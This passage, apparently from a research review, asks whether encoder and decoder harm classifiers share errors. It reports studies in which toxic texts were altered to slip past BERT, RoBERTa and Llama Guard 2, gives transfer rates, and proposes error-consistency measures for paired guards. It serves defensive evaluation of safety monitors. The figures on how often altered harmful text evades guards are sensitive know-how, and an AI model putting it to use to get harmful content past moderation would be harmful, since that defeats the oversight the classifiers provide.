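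This angle has no meaning between two backbones, because the 17th coordinate of one model's activations doesn't correspond to the 17th coordinate of another's, and the vectors may not even have the same number of coordinates. A base model and its successors are an exception, which is why the angles between their harm directions could be measured. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two networks that compute the same function. The first has features φ(x) and weights w. The second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix that cancels out in the score. Any change to the input x therefore affects both scores equally, but a change δ made directly to the features adds w·δ to the first score and w·Qδ to the second.

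If Q is a random rotation, the fraction of the effect that carries over has an average magnitude of about √(2/(πH)) in H dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that is just over 1%, and the transferred effect is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images transferred well, but changes to the internal activations mostly did not, so even networks with the same architecture can lack common coordinates.

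Alignment between two guards must therefore be measured using texts given to both. One way is to paraphrase many texts and correlate the resulting changes in the two guards' raw scores. If the guards are linear classifiers with the same features, and the paraphrases shift texts equally in all directions of feature space, this correlation is exactly cos θ, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. The correlation can also be computed for an encoder and a decoder that share no coordinates, whereas the angle cannot.

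### Measured transfer between text classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how well adversarial examples transferred among 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews. The set included BERT-type encoders and older recurrent and convolutional networks, but no pretrained decoders of the GPT type. They varied one factor at a time and compared the resulting transfer with transfer between two copies of the same model. With one of their two methods on news, changing how text was split into tokens lowered transfer by 29 percentage points, changing the architecture by 20, the word vectors by 9 and the depth by 7. The order was the same for both methods and both datasets.

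Encoder and decoder guards usually use different tokenizers too, so if an alteration fails to transfer between them, the cause may be the tokenizer rather than the attention mechanism.

Transfer was also stronger in one direction than the other, as expected from the example with unequal margins. Texts altered to mislead a recurrent network misled BERT-type models 19% of the time, while texts altered to mislead BERT-type models misled the recurrent network 36% of the time. Pretrained models were generally more resistant to transferred alterations, and among the BERT-type models, resistance was higher in those with more pretraining data.

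The most direct evidence on harm detection comes from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025). Furniturewala and Zubiaga fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic text in two datasets, Jigsaw (comments written by people) and ToxiGen. They altered texts until these encoders misclassified them, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, a decoder with 8 billion parameters. An error transferred if Llama Guard 2 classified the original text correctly but the altered version wrongly.

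| Encoder and dataset | Transfer, toxic texts (%) | Transfer, all texts (%) | Llama Guard 2 accuracy, original → altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 26.3 | 3.1 | 90.5 → 88.3 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 18.9 | 1.8 | 90.5 → 90.0 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 42.2 | 14.6 | 68.5 → 60.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30.8 | 8.3 | 68.5 → 63.6 |

We can learn very little from the Jigsaw rates, although the overall rates look reassuring. Llama Guard 2's definition of harm doesn't cover ordinary rudeness, so it flags only about 6.5% of Jigsaw's toxic comments even before they are altered, which leaves few correct verdicts that an attack could change. ToxiGen fits that definition better, and 31 to 42% of the toxic texts there transferred. This figure matters more for a safety classifier because each case is a toxic text that gets past both models.

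Alterations aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded on 80.5% of ToxiGen texts, so changing the backbone seems to offer some protection. We don't know how much of that protection comes from architecture, because the encoders and the decoder also differ in size, training data, tokenizer and definition of harm, and Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't report transfer between BERT and RoBERTa for comparison. They also didn't test equally large random changes of wording, so some of the 31 to 42% may be ordinary instability of the kind Pinneri and Louizos found, rather than errors the two models share.

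They also looked for the parts of each backbone responsible for the errors by switching off attention heads, the units that each compute one set of attention weights. Switching off a single head in the RoBERTa model for Jigsaw restored 70 points of accuracy on altered texts. That head mainly detects toxic text, so switching it off helps mostly by making the classifier flag less. Switching off two heads raised accuracy by 87 points when 10% of the altered texts were toxic, but by only 10 points when 90% were. On unaltered texts, it lowered accuracy by 37 points in a set that was 90% toxic.

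### Whether mixed pairs share fewer errors

An operator could run an encoder and a decoder together and block a text if either one flags it. The benefit depends on how often they miss the same texts. If each misses 10% of harmful texts, the pair misses 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors are identical.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency that corrects for accuracy:

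k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of texts on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For two guards that each catch 90% of harmful texts, c_exp is 0.82. If both miss the same 5% of these texts, c_obs is 0.90 and k is 0.44. Adding the second guard then reduces the share of missed texts from 10% to 5%, rather than to the 1% expected if the errors were independent.

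General chat models share many errors. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, especially among instruction-tuned models, and that moving away from the transformer may not add diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by about 8 percentage points. But accurate models agreed on wrong answers even when their architectures and developers differed.

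These results don't apply directly to guards. Some wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are more plausible than others, so agreement above 33% needn't mean that the models have the same flaws. With only two labels, two guards that are both wrong always agree, so only a measure like k is informative. The comparisons also involve models that generate text, and they don't use "architecture" to mean the difference between encoders and decoders.

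Common training data is the usual explanation for shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes it, along with similar feedback training, after finding correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But for each question, that measure subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, whatever their training, so part of the correlation may only reflect outcomes that were hard for any forecaster to predict.

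Wrong labels in a test set have the same effect on guards. Suppose two guards each make errors on 5% of texts, independently, and 5% of the labels are wrong. When both guards are right and the label is wrong, the test counts an error for each guard. The measured k is then 0.45, although the guards' actual errors are independent. Annotators often disagree about harm, so any measurement of shared errors should begin by checking the texts that both guards seem to get wrong.

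Training labels can also cause encoders and decoders to share real errors. Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders on the votes of decoder judges, and part of GLiGuard's training labels came from GPT-4.1. An encoder trained this way may repeat a decoder's mistakes even though it attends to the text differently.

GLiGuard and WildGuard learned from largely the same examples, but they must make many different errors, at least at their usual cut-offs. In GLiGuard's own evaluation, GLiGuard beat WildGuard by 20 points on one set of replies and lost by 20 points on another. No one appears to have published how many harmful texts both guards miss in a pair like this, with different backbones and similar training data. A useful baseline would be the number missed by two guards with the same backbone but different random seeds. Both pairs would need the same overall false-alarm rate, because otherwise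 the mixed pair could catch more harmful texts simply by flagging more of everything.
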